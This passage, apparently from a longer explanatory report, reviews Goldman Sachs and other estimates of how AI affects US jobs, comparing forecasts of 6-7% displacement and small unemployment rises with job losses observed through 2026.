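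Peng thought the delay came mainly from the work of reorganizing businesses. In the computer era, each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, in software, data systems and new ways of working. An Atlanta Fed survey implied about $280 billion of such spending on AI in 2026, or roughly 50 cents for each dollar of Briggs's $581 billion estimate for US AI investment. The two estimates come from different sources, and official statistics may miss some of this spending. Reorganization lagged hardware by about a decade in the computer era, so the low ratio suggests a delay more than a permanent failure.

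### What later work found about jobs

In March 2023 Briggs and Kodnani estimated that AI might replace 7% of US jobs. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) gives almost the same figure as the baseline estimate by Briggs and Sarah Dong, with 6–7% of workers displaced if companies adopt AI widely and a range of 3–14% under other assumptions. The two estimates are not independent, since Briggs worked on both and the later one used the same 15% productivity gain.

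Briggs and Dong looked more closely at which jobs were at risk. For over 800 occupations, they considered how repetitive the tasks were, how much harm an AI error would do, how the tasks depended on each other, and whether their value justified automation. They found computer programmers among the most vulnerable, whereas the 2023 method had put computing jobs only slightly above the national average.

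Briggs and Kodnani expected most displaced workers to find other jobs. In the past, each extra point of productivity growth from technology had raised the unemployment rate by about 0.3 points, and the effect had usually vanished within two years. They therefore forecast that unemployment would rise by half a point during the transition. The rise is much smaller than the 6–7% of workers displaced because the displacement is spread over about ten years. If 0.65% of workers lose their jobs each year and each takes about a year to find another, unemployment is about 0.65 points higher at any one time.

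In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), Briggs repeated the 300 million and 6–7% figures and estimated that unemployment would rise by 0.6 percentage points, but warned that the effect would be much larger if companies adopted AI sooner. Hatzius said that September that unemployment in ten years would probably be close to its current 4.1%.

Actual job losses so far are small. Peng estimated in April 2026 that AI had reduced US job growth by about 16,000 a month over the past year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) shows that the 16,000 is net of about 9,000 jobs a month that AI had added in occupations where it helps people do their work, so the loss in occupations where it replaces them must have been about 25,000 a month.

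The 16,000 estimate does not fully account for jobs building data centers, or for extra demand as AI raises productivity and incomes, so the true loss is probably smaller. Briggs reported in March 2026 that construction jobs linked to data centers had grown by 216,000 since 2022, or roughly 5,000 to 6,000 a month. Not all of those jobs exist because of AI, but even half of them would offset a noticeable part of the loss.

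Before those offsets, 25,000 jobs a month is about 300,000 a year, or 0.2% of US employment. The 6–7% estimate, spread evenly over ten years, implies more than three times that. The comparison is loose, because slower job growth reflects both people who lost their jobs and people who were never hired. Companies report even smaller effects. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, about 90% of firms reported no effect on employment over the past three years, though only about 60% expected no effect over the next three.

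There are signs that the effect is growing. As of April 2024, unemployment had followed the same path in jobs with high and low exposure to AI. In August 2025 Briggs and Dong still found no significant link between exposure and job growth across the economy, although unemployment among tech workers in their twenties had risen by almost 3 percentage points that year. By October 2026 Goldman had found that US industries outside manufacturing where more firms used AI had slower job growth and higher unemployment, with both links statistically significant. This doesn't prove that AI was the cause, because industries that were already cutting costs may have been quicker to adopt it.

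The forecast that displacement will be mostly temporary is the hardest to judge so far. It depends on workers finding new jobs within about two years, and the clearest signs of losses beyond the technology sector are only months old. The test will be whether people who have already lost work to AI have jobs again by 2028.
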